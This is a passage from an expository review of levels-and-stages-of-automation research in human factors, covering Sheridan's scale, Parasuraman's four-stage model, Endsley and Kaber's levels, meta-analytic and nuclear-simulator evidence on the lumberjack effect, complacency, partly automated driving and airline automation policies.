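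| Arrangement | Routes sent | Bad routes sent | Routes sent unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or veto, and she examines all 100 in time | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval, and she has time to examine 60 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Veto, and she has time to examine 60 | 94 | 4 | 40 |
| Approval, and she says yes to all 100 without looking | 100 | 10 | 100 |

Level 5, which requires the controller's approval, and level 6, which gives her a limited time to veto, produce identical results when she has enough time to examine all 100 routes. If she has time to examine only 60, level 6 lets the other 40 through unexamined, which fits its usual ranking as the more automatic level. But if she habitually approves everything, level 5 lets all 100 through and is in practice more automatic than level 6 with a careful controller.

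Requiring approval isn't always safer either. If she has time to review only 60 routes, 40 flights keep heading for the storm, though the program had proposed good routes for 36 of them. A veto makes sense when doing nothing is dangerous and most of the program's proposals are good, while approval is better when a wrong action is worse than a delay.

The visual analytics review describes a system close to the boundary between levels 5 and 6. The program proposes merging or splitting groups of documents, gives the user some time to accept or decline, and makes the change if the user clicks to accept. Its level depends on what happens if the time runs out before the user clicks anything.

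### Control over the level itself

A system's level also doesn't show who chose it. Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, separates the level of automation from the authority to allocate. Two controllers might use the same program at level 7, but one chose that level and can lower it to level 3 whenever she wants, while the other's employer locked it there. The first controller has much more say over what happens.

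*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the single scale "mind-limiting" for a related reason. If human control and computer autonomy are opposite ends of one line, designers can add automation only by taking control away from people. The paper puts human control and automation on separate axes and recommends designing for high levels of both. For example, a routing program could find, test and rank every route by itself while letting the controller set the safety margin, change the ranking and redraw any path. This seems possible for many tools, but less so where events move too fast for anyone to use the controls.

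The scale barely covers the work a computer does before there are options to choose from. If the FAA's SMART system recommends reroutes, it is somewhere between levels 2 and 4, depending on how many it shows. If the specialists use its forecast to work out the reroutes themselves, the computer offers no options, and the nearest fit is level 1, the same as for a controller without a computer. Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by rating each of their four stages separately.

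## Four stages of automation, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens based their model on a simple account of how people deal with a problem. They take in information, work out what it means, decide what to do and then do it. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that a machine can help with any of these stages or take it over, and that the level of automation can differ from one stage to the next. For the storm, the low and high ends might look like this:

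| Stage | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | The program highlights flights near the storm and leaves the rest visible | It hides every flight it treats as irrelevant |
| Information analysis | It draws a line showing where an aircraft will be in five minutes | It combines weather, wind and traffic into one risk score for each flight |
| Decision and action selection | It lists possible routes | It picks a route without asking anyone |
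| Action implementation | The controller reads the clearance out over the radio | The program sends the clearance to the cockpit |

The model grew out of an earlier report that Wickens and Parasuraman helped edit, the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998). It had three scales. One was for information, one was for decisions and used the ten levels, and one was for carrying out actions and had only two settings, manual and automatic. The panel behind the report rated information automation by six features:

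- filtering the data;
- sending each item to the people who need it;
- transforming raw data, for example by turning the positions and speeds of two aircraft into a time until they meet;
- showing how certain the information is;
- checking sensors against each other;
- understanding what a user asks to see.

The 2000 model split this scale in two, so that collecting data and interpreting it each got a level.

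The levels at different stages can vary fairly independently. A hospital could have a computer diagnose patients and leave the treatment to a doctor, or have a doctor diagnose them and a computer automatically choose the treatment. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) applies the same four stages to office work, where automating the first stage can mean producing a dashboard of sales figures.

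### The profiles of two real systems

A system's automation profile lists its level at each of the four stages. If SMART only supplies forecasts, for example, its profile shows a high level of automation for analysis and none for the decision, whereas on the ten-level list it could only be at level 1.

A team at Airbus has worked out a profile for the arrival manager, a program that helps controllers line up aircraft for landing. Ruscio, Metge and colleagues (2024), in *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, rate each stage from 0 (no support) to 5 (fully automated):

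- Acquisition, level 3. The program collects flight plans, radar data and weather by preset criteria, which the controller can change.
- Analysis, level 5. It predicts each flight's path and calculates a landing sequence without help.
- Decision, level 2. It proposes, for instance, that a flight lose two minutes, and the controller approves this or does something else.
- Implementation, level 0. The controller gives the pilot the instructions.

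A single number for this system would hide the contrast between its fully automatic analysis and its fully manual implementation.

The second system is TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets dangerously close. Normally the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus developed a version in which the autopilot flies it. *Not all or nothing, not all the same* (Save, 2014) classifies both versions with a scheme from SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management. Both are at level 4 out of 6 for decision, because TCAS gives the pilot a single specific instruction. For implementation, the manual version is at level 2 out of 8 and the autopilot version is at level 6.

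Some people outside the cockpit had described the new version as taking the pilot out of the loop. Save disagrees, since the crew still has to monitor the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot. He is right that the new version took less of the decision away from the pilot than they supposed. TCAS already made most of the decision in the old version, which looked more manual because a person moved the controls.

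Save makes a similar point about the common belief that aircraft are more automated than control rooms. Of the 26 automated functions his project examined, those on aircraft mostly carried out actions, while those for controllers mostly collected and analysed information. People tend to think of functions that carry out actions as real automation.

The levels in these two profiles aren't comparable. The SESAR scheme has five levels above manual for each of the two information stages, six for decisions and eight for actions, so a 4 means something different in each column. The Airbus team gave all four stages the same six levels and tried to keep the meaning of each level constant across the stages.

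### Choosing the levels

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to use the model to decide what to automate as well as to describe it. Their procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Decide which stages of the work to automate.
2. Choose a provisional level for each.
3. Predict the effects on the people involved. The main ones are mental workload, situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next), complacency (trusting the automation too much to check it) and loss of skill.
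4. Adjust the levels until these effects are acceptable.
5. Consider how reliable the automation is and what a wrong decision or action would cost, and adjust again.
6. Repeat as the design develops.

Suppose a designer starts with a program that picks a route around the storm and sends it unless the controller objects. Her workload falls, but she may lose track of why flights are turning, stop checking the routes and eventually forget how to find one herself. The designer lowers the level of automation at the decision stage so that the program only suggests a route. He then learns that the storm forecast is often wrong half an hour ahead and that a bad route could take an aircraft into hail, so he also has the controller send the route herself. The program still gathers and analyses all the data.

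Designers consider reliability late in the procedure, but it affects the earlier steps too. Complacency does no harm if the automation never fails, and a program that constantly gives false alarms may add to the workload it was supposed to reduce. This is one reason designers have to repeat the procedure.

Save describes a real case in which the best level of automation depended on reliability. Some tools for detecting conflicts between flights check a route only when the controller asks, while others raise an alert automatically. Automatic alerts gave better support in simple airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing or descending, the tools predicted flight paths less accurately. The automatic tools then produced so many nuisance alerts that the on-request tools were more useful.

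For air traffic control as a whole, the National Research Council panel made these recommendations in 1998, and the 2000 paper gives similar advice:

- Automate the gathering, combining and display of information to a high level, provided the automation is reliable.
- Automate decisions to a high level where there is little uncertainty or risk. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller is an example, because the consequences are easy to predict.
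- For riskier decisions, let the program suggest one preferred action but go no further, which is level 4 of the ten. Instructions to an aircraft can be in this group, since the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow them incorrectly.
- Where the program narrows the options to a few or to one, have the controller carry out the action by hand or by voice.

The panel made the last recommendation because it expected controllers to be more likely to review a suggestion if they had to act on it themselves. It used a low level of automation at one stage to offset a high level at the stage before, which is hardly possible with a single scale. But this check may be weak, because a busy controller can read a clearance aloud without thinking about it.

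The panel would accept more automation of risky decisions only if the design prevented losses of vigilance, situation awareness, skill and teamwork, and let people recover from failures. It also wanted designers to consider allowing users to change the level of automation to suit their workload.

Parasuraman and colleagues describe the model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and to what extent, which seems too strong. The procedure has no rule for how much loss of situation awareness to accept for a given reduction in workload, so two careful designers could end up with different profiles. Designers also need the human performance data that Price had found missing in 1985. The procedure works better as a checklist of harms that designers might otherwise overlook.

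### Separating the options from the choice

In the same years, Mica Endsley and David Kaber were developing their own scheme, which divided the work differently. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) uses four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They wanted to find intermediate levels of automation that kept the operator involved.

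Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, list ten levels, each with a different division of the four functions:

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
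| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

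Levels 7 and 8 show why it helps to separate generating options from selecting one. At level 7, a rigid system, the controller can choose any route on the program's list but can't add one. At level 8, automated decision making, she can add routes, but the program chooses among them.

Suppose the program lists three routes that would delay a flight by 8, 11 and 14 minutes, but misses a fourth, through a gap in the storm, that would delay it by only 5. In a rigid system, the controller can't do better than 8 minutes. In automated decision making, she can add the 5-minute route, and the program will choose it if it scores routes correctly. But if the program had found all four routes and scored them badly, the rigid system would be better, because she could overrule the scores. A designer therefore needs to know whether the program is more likely to miss good routes or to misjudge them.

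The four-stage model puts generating options and selecting one in the same stage, called decision and action selection. The ten-level list separates them at levels 2 to 4, but it has no level at which a person adds options and the computer chooses among them.

The same arrangement can also look much more automated on one list than on the other. If a program finds the routes, the controller picks one and the program sends it, the system is at level 7 on Endsley and Kaber's list. On the Sheridan and Verplank scale, it would be at about level 2 or 3.

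Endsley and Kaber's scheme, in turn, doesn't separate collecting data from analysing it. They define monitoring as scanning displays to perceive the state of the system, so a program that forecasts storms has no obvious place in the scheme. A designer who wanted to separate collecting data from analysing it, and generating options from selecting one, would need five functions: acquiring, analysing, generating, selecting and implementing.

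*Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, a report by Mississippi State University and SA Technologies on a 1999 project for NASA, describes how Kaber's team applied the scheme to the automatic flight systems of the MD-11 airliner. The airliner could fly itself for hours along a path that somebody else had planned, but many of its existing modes only helped pilots carry out actions. To study higher levels in a simulator, the team had to imagine an additional program that could generate flight plans, evaluate them and choose the best.

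### Ranking one profile above another

Researchers often want to know how increasing automation affects people, so they need to determine which of two systems is more automated. The ten-level list gives them one number per system to compare, while a profile gives them four, one for each stage.

Degree of automation is a ranking that combines levels and stages. Researchers who wanted to pool experiments on very different systems based it on three postulates, each of which assumes that everything else is equal:

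1. A higher level is more automation.
2. A later stage is more automation.
3. Higher levels combined with more automated stages are more automation.

The autopilot-flown version of TCAS has a higher degree of automation than the manual version by the first postulate, because only the level for implementation changed, and it rose. Ruscio and colleagues suggest that in heavier traffic an arrival manager could go from level 2 to 3 for decisions and from 0 to 4 for implementation, which is also clearly an increase.

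The postulates don't help rank two systems when one has a higher level at an earlier stage and the other has a lower level at a later stage, which the researchers called a confound. For example, one program might produce an excellent storm forecast and leave the routes to the controller, while another leaves her to interpret the data but offers her a few routes. To rank them, we would need to know how much automation each level adds, so that we could weigh a large step in forecasting against a small one in choosing routes. The researchers doubted that anyone could measure this.

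Such cases are common among the possible profiles. If each of the four stages can be manual, low or high, there are 3⁴ = 81 profiles, which make 3,240 pairs. The safest way to rank a pair is to compare the profiles stage by stage and count one as more automated only if it is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more.

With three levels at a single stage, there are six ways to choose a first and a second level so that the second is at least as high. For four stages, there are 6⁴ = 1,296. The two profiles are identical in 81 of these, which leaves 1,215 pairs that can be ranked, or 37.5% of all pairs of different profiles. The share falls as the scales become finer, reaching 23% with six levels at each stage, as in the Airbus framework.

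Under the later-stage postulate, swapping the levels of two stages increases automation whenever the higher level moves to the later stage, so some of the remaining pairs can be ranked. Together with level-by-level comparison, the postulate ranks 2,226 of the 3,240 pairs (69%) and leaves 1,014 unranked.

But the postulate requires that high levels be comparable across stages and that later stages matter more. Under the second assumption, a program that only transmits the clearances a controller types would count as more automated than one that only forecasts the weather, although most people would probably say that the forecasting program does more work.

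Designers often automate later stages on top of earlier ones, which is one defence of the postulate. But the second system is then at least as automated at every stage, so comparing levels stage by stage already ranks the two systems. The postulate makes a difference only when a later stage gains automation and an earlier one loses it, and it is least convincing in those cases.

The National Research Council panel warned that its scales showed only qualitative, relative levels and that it didn't intend them as ordinal. Researchers who rank whole profiles assume more order than that. This may seldom cause problems in practice, because real systems don't cover all 81 profiles evenly and experimenters tend to compare systems with an obvious order. The ranking is adequate for describing the experiments that the researchers pooled, since none of them involved a confound, but a designer can't use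 it to choose between a better forecast and a list of routes.

Endsley and Kaber's ten levels have the same problem, even though they are numbered. From level 3 to level 4, the computer starts to share in generating options but loses part of the implementing. From 6 to 7, it takes over generating but loses its share in selecting, and from 7 to 8 it does roughly the reverse. Three of the nine steps therefore increase the automation of one function and reduce that of another.

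### Stages that overlap and loop

An air traffic controller usually starts to decide before she has finished gathering information. She considers sending a flight north, checks the wind there, notices other traffic and reconsiders. Her tentative decision determines which information she collects next, so the later stages feed back into the first.

The National Research Council panel wrote that acquiring information and selecting actions interact through feedback loops in both people and machines, but that it was convenient to treat them separately. In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues conceded that their four-stage model greatly simplifies human thinking and that the stages overlap in time in most tasks. They defended the model as a practical aid to design, not as a theory of the mind.

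This defence is reasonable as long as designers can tell which stage a function belongs to. The imaginary MD-11 program had to evaluate the safety and efficiency of flight plans, including those made by the pilots. Evaluating a plan could be analysis, because it produces information, or part of the decision, because it largely determines which plan is chosen. Ruscio and colleagues report that even experts can struggle to assign levels, and that some distinctions, such as between sensing and perceiving, may require specialist knowledge.

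Because the stages overlap, the level of automation at one stage can also affect how much control a person has at another. A program that hides flights it classifies as irrelevant has highly automated acquisition. If the controller still makes every decision, the profile shows full human control at the third stage, decision. But she can't reroute a flight she doesn't see, so automation at the first stage has already removed some of her choices.

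Ruscio and colleagues point out that the stages come from work on ordinary human-computer interaction and may be too simple for AI-based systems. A neural network trained to turn radar images directly into recommended routes may have no separate steps for predicting the storm and comparing routes. A designer can still rate the output the controller receives, but rating the network's analysis and decision separately would be largely guesswork.

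Kaber himself later questioned how useful such frameworks are to designers. Wickens (2017) replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of these concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning went further and asked why advice to designers was still tied to a model whose predictive value they doubted.

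## Experiments on the degree of automation

Much of the design advice based on levels and stages of automation depends on the prediction that, as the degree of automation rises, people and machines will perform better together while the automation works, but people will perform worse when it fails. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Researchers test it by comparing routine performance, when the automation is working, with failure performance, when it stops or makes a mistake.

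Under the same prediction, workload and situation awareness should both fall as automation increases. An operator with less to do turns to other work, loses track of what the automation is doing, and then has to take over without knowing the current situation. Kaber and Endsley call such operators "out of the loop", whether they accept or reject a computer's actions or only watch.

Whether more automation is worth having depends on how often it fails. Suppose a program that used to give the controller only a forecast now also chooses routes, which saves one minute per flight on evenings when the program works and adds 50 minutes per flight on evenings when it fails. The change saves time on average if the program fails on fewer than one evening in 51. To work this out, a designer needs to know the size of both effects, but most of the experiments show only their direction.

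### Early experiments with failing automation

Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. They compared five arrangements, from fully manual to fully automatic, and then made the expert system fail. People who had relied on the automation took longer to make decisions after the failure and had poorer situation awareness. These problems were worst with full automation and less severe with intermediate arrangements, in which people still took part in the decisions.

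Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working out an answer to receiving one. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they have produced it themselves, which they call the generation effect. A controller who chose a flight's route herself will probably remember why it is turning north.

Endsley and Kaber ran a larger test of their own ten levels. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes how 30 people performed a simulated control task in which the automation failed several times. The results differed by function:

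- Implementing: people performed best when the computer carried out the actions, but they recovered less well when it failed.
- Selecting: when the computer chose the option, people had a lower workload and better situation awareness, but performance improved only slightly.
- Generating: when the human and the computer both generated options, they did significantly worse than when either did it alone.

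The result for generating options is surprising, since two sources should find at least as many good options as one. A likely explanation is that the operator spends time reading the computer's options as well as thinking up her own. Bainbridge cited a study with a similar explanation. Human and computer generate options together at four of Endsley and Kaber's ten levels, all intermediate. Keeping people involved therefore doesn't guarantee a good arrangement, because their involvement may take more time than it is worth.

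The experiment supports the lumberjack effect for implementing actions but goes against it for selecting them, because situation awareness improved when the computer did the selecting. One possible reason is that people who don't have to choose have more time to look at the screen.

### Pooling 18 experiments

Single experiments of this size can't settle much. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where DOA stands for degree of automation, describe a meta-analysis that Onnasch led in 2014. Her team found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of them reported the size of their effects, so the team worked with rankings:

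1. Rank the systems in each experiment from least to most automated.
2. Rank the results. Two systems get different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant, and otherwise they tie.
3. Calculate Kendall's tau, a correlation between the two rankings. Take every pair of systems, subtract the number of pairs in which the more automated system scored lower from the number in which it scored higher, and divide by the number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. The result lies between −1 and 1.
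4. Average the taus across experiments, and test whether the average differs from zero in the predicted direction.

For example, if an experiment compares three systems and the most automated one does significantly better than the other two, which don't differ significantly from each other, tau is 0.82. If an experiment compares two systems, any significant difference gives a tau of 1 or −1.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
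|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Failure performance | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Workload | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

All four averages have the predicted sign. The evidence that more automation improves routine performance is strong, since 12 of the 16 experiments found an improvement and only one found the reverse. Five of the nine experiments on failure performance found that more automation made it worse.

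A tau shows how consistently the results follow the order of automation, but not how large the differences are. A significant delay of half a second counts as much as a significant delay of ten minutes. A large delay in a very small experiment may not count at all, because it didn't reach significance.

The p values are also one-tailed, so they are half what two-tailed tests would give. A one-tailed test considers only the predicted direction, which is defensible when researchers have made a prediction in advance, while a two-tailed test allows for an effect in either direction. With two-tailed tests, p would be about .06 for failure performance and about .10 for situation awareness, both above the usual threshold of .05. Routine performance would still be well below it. The p value for workload appears to be a mistake, because the test statistic the team reported for 12 experiments corresponds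 to a one-tailed p of about .11.

The benefit of automation is therefore much better established than the harm, partly because fewer experiments measured the harm and partly because they measured it in different ways. For situation awareness, the team combined direct questions about the state of the system with indirect signs, such as operators following the automation's wrong advice.

Onnasch's team also found that the trade-off was stronger in the six experiments that compared automation of the first two stages, acquiring and analysing information, with automation that also helped select actions. In these experiments, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for failure performance. The team concluded that if failures are a serious concern, people should stay involved in choosing and carrying out actions. The generation effect would explain this, since people who still choose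 their own actions stay more aware of the situation.

This finding is the most useful to designers, but little evidence supports it. Only two of the six experiments measured failure performance, with taus of −.82 and −1, and two members of Onnasch's team had helped run both. The team also found the boundary after looking at the results and trying other explanations, such as the participants' experience, the number of tasks and the design of the displays. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, recovery suffered when the computer implemented actions, which suggests a different boundary.

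The team found no safe middle level of automation, though Endsley and Kiris had suggested there was one. Every increase seemed to carry some risk. Slides from a 2021 presentation to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also describe a tradeoff in which reducing automation makes failures less harmful but gives up some of the benefits.

### Nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator

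Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, who usually had little time to learn the task. Jamieson and Skraaning picked out the other four and found little sign of the lumberjack effect:

| Participants | Routine performance | Failure performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force personnel new to the task | −.82 | Not measured | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel | 0 | Not measured | 0 |
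| En route air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | Not measured | Not measured |

These four are also weak evidence against the effect. Only one measured failure performance, and some were tiny, with six participants in one and three per condition in another. The ranking method records nonsignificant results as zero, but defenders of the lumberjack effect later pointed out that results in three of the four leaned in the predicted direction. In the controllers' experiment, for instance, people tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid (p = .14).

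Jamieson and Skraaning had better evidence from the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme based in Norway that tests operators in realistic simulators. Their *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* describes four of the project's studies.

In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, and the operators supported it when systems failed. The researchers searched the data for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which they had not. After experts examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

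A 1998 study also raised doubts about whether levels of automation can be measured. Experts had designed six scenarios with high or low levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check these ratings by counting the automatic devices in each scenario, how long they ran and how much the operators did by hand. Different ways of combining the figures could justify almost any rating. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by varying the automation while keeping everything else the same, which is harder to do in a working plant.

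The other two studies, both from 2002, varied how much a computer helped operators follow written procedures. In one, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance during failures. Jamieson and Skraaning describe that study's participants inconsistently, once as mostly engineers and once as licensed operators.

They published the other as their main test of the lumberjack effect, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight crews of three licensed operators each worked at four degrees of automation, starting with manual procedures. Each session went like this:

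1. The crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system. One valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a second valve to block it.
2. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant, such as a leak, brought the relief system into use. The stuck valve could now cause a rapid loss of coolant and fall in temperature.
3. The reactor shut down automatically, which opened the faulty valve again.

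The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the failure. Situation awareness rose with automation, which is the opposite of the prediction.

### Five objections and the replies

Wickens and his colleagues published five objections in 2020. Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), and the argument resumed in 2024.

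The most basic objection was that a valve had failed, not the automation. The procedure software was there to help the crew with this sort of problem, and Wickens and colleagues thought more of such help might well improve fault management. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the stuck valve also prevented the software from moving on to its next step, so the operators did lose its support. At least one critic who agreed with most of the other objections accepted this reply, because real automation often fails when something it depends on breaks. The experiment therefore seems a fair test of this kind of failure, but it doesn't show what happens when the software gives wrong instructions.

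Wickens and colleagues had a stronger objection to the finding on situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight measurements of the plant had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that nobody has properly validated any measure of situation awareness for this kind of work, and that stopping a simulation to ask questions disrupts it. These are good reasons for choosing the ratings, but the ratings still don't measure what the operators knew at the time. The rise in measured situation awareness is therefore weak evidence against the lumberjack effect, though the experiment also provides no evidence that situation awareness fell.

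As predicted, the operators reported more difficulty with being out of the loop and worse cooperation with the system as automation increased, and both trends were statistically significant. Wickens and colleagues complained that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight. The ratings may reflect unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation, as Jamieson and Skraaning suggested, but experienced operators may also notice a risk that doesn't show up in four test sessions.

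Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews were enough to detect a difference in failure performance. Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no significant difference, with p values of .78 for response time and .70 for task performance. They put the statistical power of this larger analysis at .94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. This makes a large effect unlikely, but a small one could still matter in a nuclear plant, where a single bad response can have very serious consequences.

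The last objection was that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show whether automation improved one kind of performance at the expense of the other. Jamieson and Skraaning had acknowledged this in 2019, but in 2018 they had listed the experiment's null result under routine performance when comparing it with the other studies of professionals. It is evidently hard to say whether a crew dealing with a stuck valve is doing routine work or coping with a failure.

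Critics also noted in 2024 that every scenario included a stuck valve, so crews may have expected one after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that many crews still failed to find the solution or found it late. The critics argued that the lumberjack effect concerns probabilities, so a few negative results can't refute it. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that supporters present the effect as a general prediction about how people respond to automation, and that it should appear in realistic work.

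The critics also drew evidence from a set of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation, 58% of which they classified as cases of people being out of the loop or lacking situation awareness. This shows that the problem occurs among professionals. But the set leaves out flights on which automation prevented an accident and doesn't compare degrees of automation, so it can't show that the problem gets worse as automation increases.

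Onnasch's team has shown that automation usually improves routine performance in simple tasks, and has weaker evidence that it worsens performance when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that nobody had good grounds for applying the finding about failures to expert operators. Their experiment makes a large effect unlikely for one kind of automation and one kind of failure. Neither team has measured how well experts perform when a system that normally makes their decisions starts making bad ones.

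### What counts as an automation failure

The disagreement about the valve led to a broader argument. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers define failure either too narrowly or too broadly. On a narrow definition, the automation suddenly stops working for no apparent reason. On a broad one, anything it does that surprises the operator is a failure. They proposed several categories in between, which would look like this for a program that reroutes flights:

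- Elementary failure: the program crashes.
- Systemic failure: the program runs normally, but a faulty sensor gives it the wrong wind speed and it picks a bad route.
- Breakdown in interaction: the program switches to favouring short routes over smooth ones and doesn't make the change visible to the controller.

They put human and organisational slips, such as turning the program off by accident, in a separate category.

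Fifteen commentaries followed. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke wanted to place failures within the wider system of people and machines. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) proposed a complementary scheme based on an existing division of human behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge. Others objected that the categories overlapped, or that nobody had shown that people respond differently to each. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted that they had no such evidence yet.

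There are good reasons to expect a difference. If the program crashes, the controller knows she has to choose the routes herself, but if it recommends a plausible route based on the wrong wind speed, she first has to notice the mistake. A person could be good at taking over and bad at noticing mistakes, or the other way round.

Experiments mostly cover a narrow range of failures. One commentary classified the failures in 93 driving studies and found that 82 involved breakdowns in interaction, usually the car entering an unexpected mode, and only two were systemic. None of the commentaries defended this practice as realistic. The narrow range weakens the evidence on both sides, because the average effect of automation on performance during failures may depend on which failures the experimenters chose.

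### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency and automation bias are two common explanations for why people perform poorly when automation fails. Complacency, according to slides from NASA, is the failure to monitor an otherwise reliable system. One of their examples is a China Airlines jet that rolled over after its crew failed to monitor engine thrust. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on what a machine indicates instead of checking it against other information. It produces errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine didn't alert them, and errors of commission, when they follow its wrong advice.

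A questionnaire about trust can't replace a record of what people looked at and which advice they followed. According to slides from the National Academies, trust is an attitude and dependence is behaviour, and the correlation between them is often low. People may ignore a system they trust because they enjoy doing the task themselves, or use one they distrust because they are overloaded or their employer requires it.

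To measure automation bias, researchers also need to know how often people make the same errors without the machine. If 30% of controllers accept a certain bad route when a program recommends it, and 10% would have chosen it unaided, the program accounts for only 20 of those 30 percentage points.

The bias can be severe with AI advice. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions lowered radiologists' accuracy by 35 to 60 percentage points, a loss of 44% to 75% of the readings they would otherwise have got right. If an AI were wrong in only 2% of cases, however, a drop of that size in those cases would lower overall accuracy by just 0.7 to 1.2 points. Good advice in the other 98% could easily make up for that, though it would not help patients whose cancers were missed.

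The presentation of AI advice may matter as much as its accuracy. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that systems intended to support human decisions often automate them by accident. If a program shows an air traffic controller its recommended route around a storm before she has studied the storm, it has already done the analysis for her. She still formally makes the decision, but she may be doing little more than supervising. They argue this without measuring it, though it fits the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they produce it themselves.

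Laboratory measurements of complacency are hard to apply to ordinary work. Most experiments include several failures in one session. People often miss the first and then catch more of the later ones, so their average detection rate makes them look more vigilant than they would be with a system that fails once a year. On the other hand, experimenters usually make failures occur at random, while experienced operators can learn where their automation is weak. A controller who knows that her program is less reliable for climbing aircraft can check those flights more carefully.

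### Partly automated driving

Studies of driving observe people working with fairly reliable automation for longer. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants, 19 of them on real roads and 22 in simulators. Each study compared manual driving with partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over.

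With the automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as using a phone. Mental workload did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Under the lumberjack effect, workload should fall, but supervising the car may take about as much effort as the automation saves. Some individual studies found a higher workload under automation and others a lower one, and they measured it in many ways, from questionnaires to heart rate and brain activity.

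Some of the studies that Vasta and Biondi reviewed suggest that attention declines with experience or time:

- Among 32 drivers on real roads, the automation made no overall difference to how much they did other things. Those who already had experience with such systems did more of them when it was on.
- Ten drivers took part in a four-week study. With the automation on, they handled their phones more later on but not at first.
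- In a simulator study of 48 people over three days, glances away from the road grew longer toward the end of the drive with automation but not without it.

These findings are what one would expect from complacency, and they suggest that a single short session underestimates it.

Vasta and Biondi left out studies that looked only at drivers taking back control, so their results concern attention and workload, not how well drivers cope when the automation fails. Looking away is less dangerous while the car is steering itself properly than in manual driving. Other experiments have linked situation awareness to the time people need to take over after a problem, so the extra glances away from the road probably slow some drivers down. These figures can't show how long the delay is or how often it leads to a crash.

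## Levels in use for aircraft, cars and AI agents

Airlines wrote levels of automation into their instructions to pilots. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which advised the FAA, had members from regulators, manufacturers, airlines, a pilots' union and universities. Its *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) found that policies varied widely, even between airlines with the same type of aircraft. Some airlines let pilots use whatever automation they considered appropriate, and others required the highest level possible in the circumstances.

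Several airlines started with a simple hierarchy of rigidly defined automation levels, but after using it in training and in service, they concluded that no such hierarchy existed. On an airliner, the autopilot moves the controls, the flight director shows the pilot where to steer, the autothrottle sets the engine power and the flight management system holds the planned route. Pilots select these features separately and combine them in different ways.

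Four features that can each be on or off allow 16 combinations, though some would be of little use. A hierarchy that starts with all four off and adds one at a time includes only five. If it adds the autopilot before the autothrottle, it has no level for a pilot who steers by hand while the autothrottle controls engine power. The airlines rewrote their policies so that pilots could choose a suitable combination without having to name its level.

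The working group also doubted the common advice in these policies that confused pilots should turn off all the automation. On some aircraft it may be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the automatic thrust on.

These findings come from interviews. The group didn't count the airlines that had dropped their levels or compare their safety records before and after. The levels were evidently awkward to use, but nobody showed that they made flying more dangerous.

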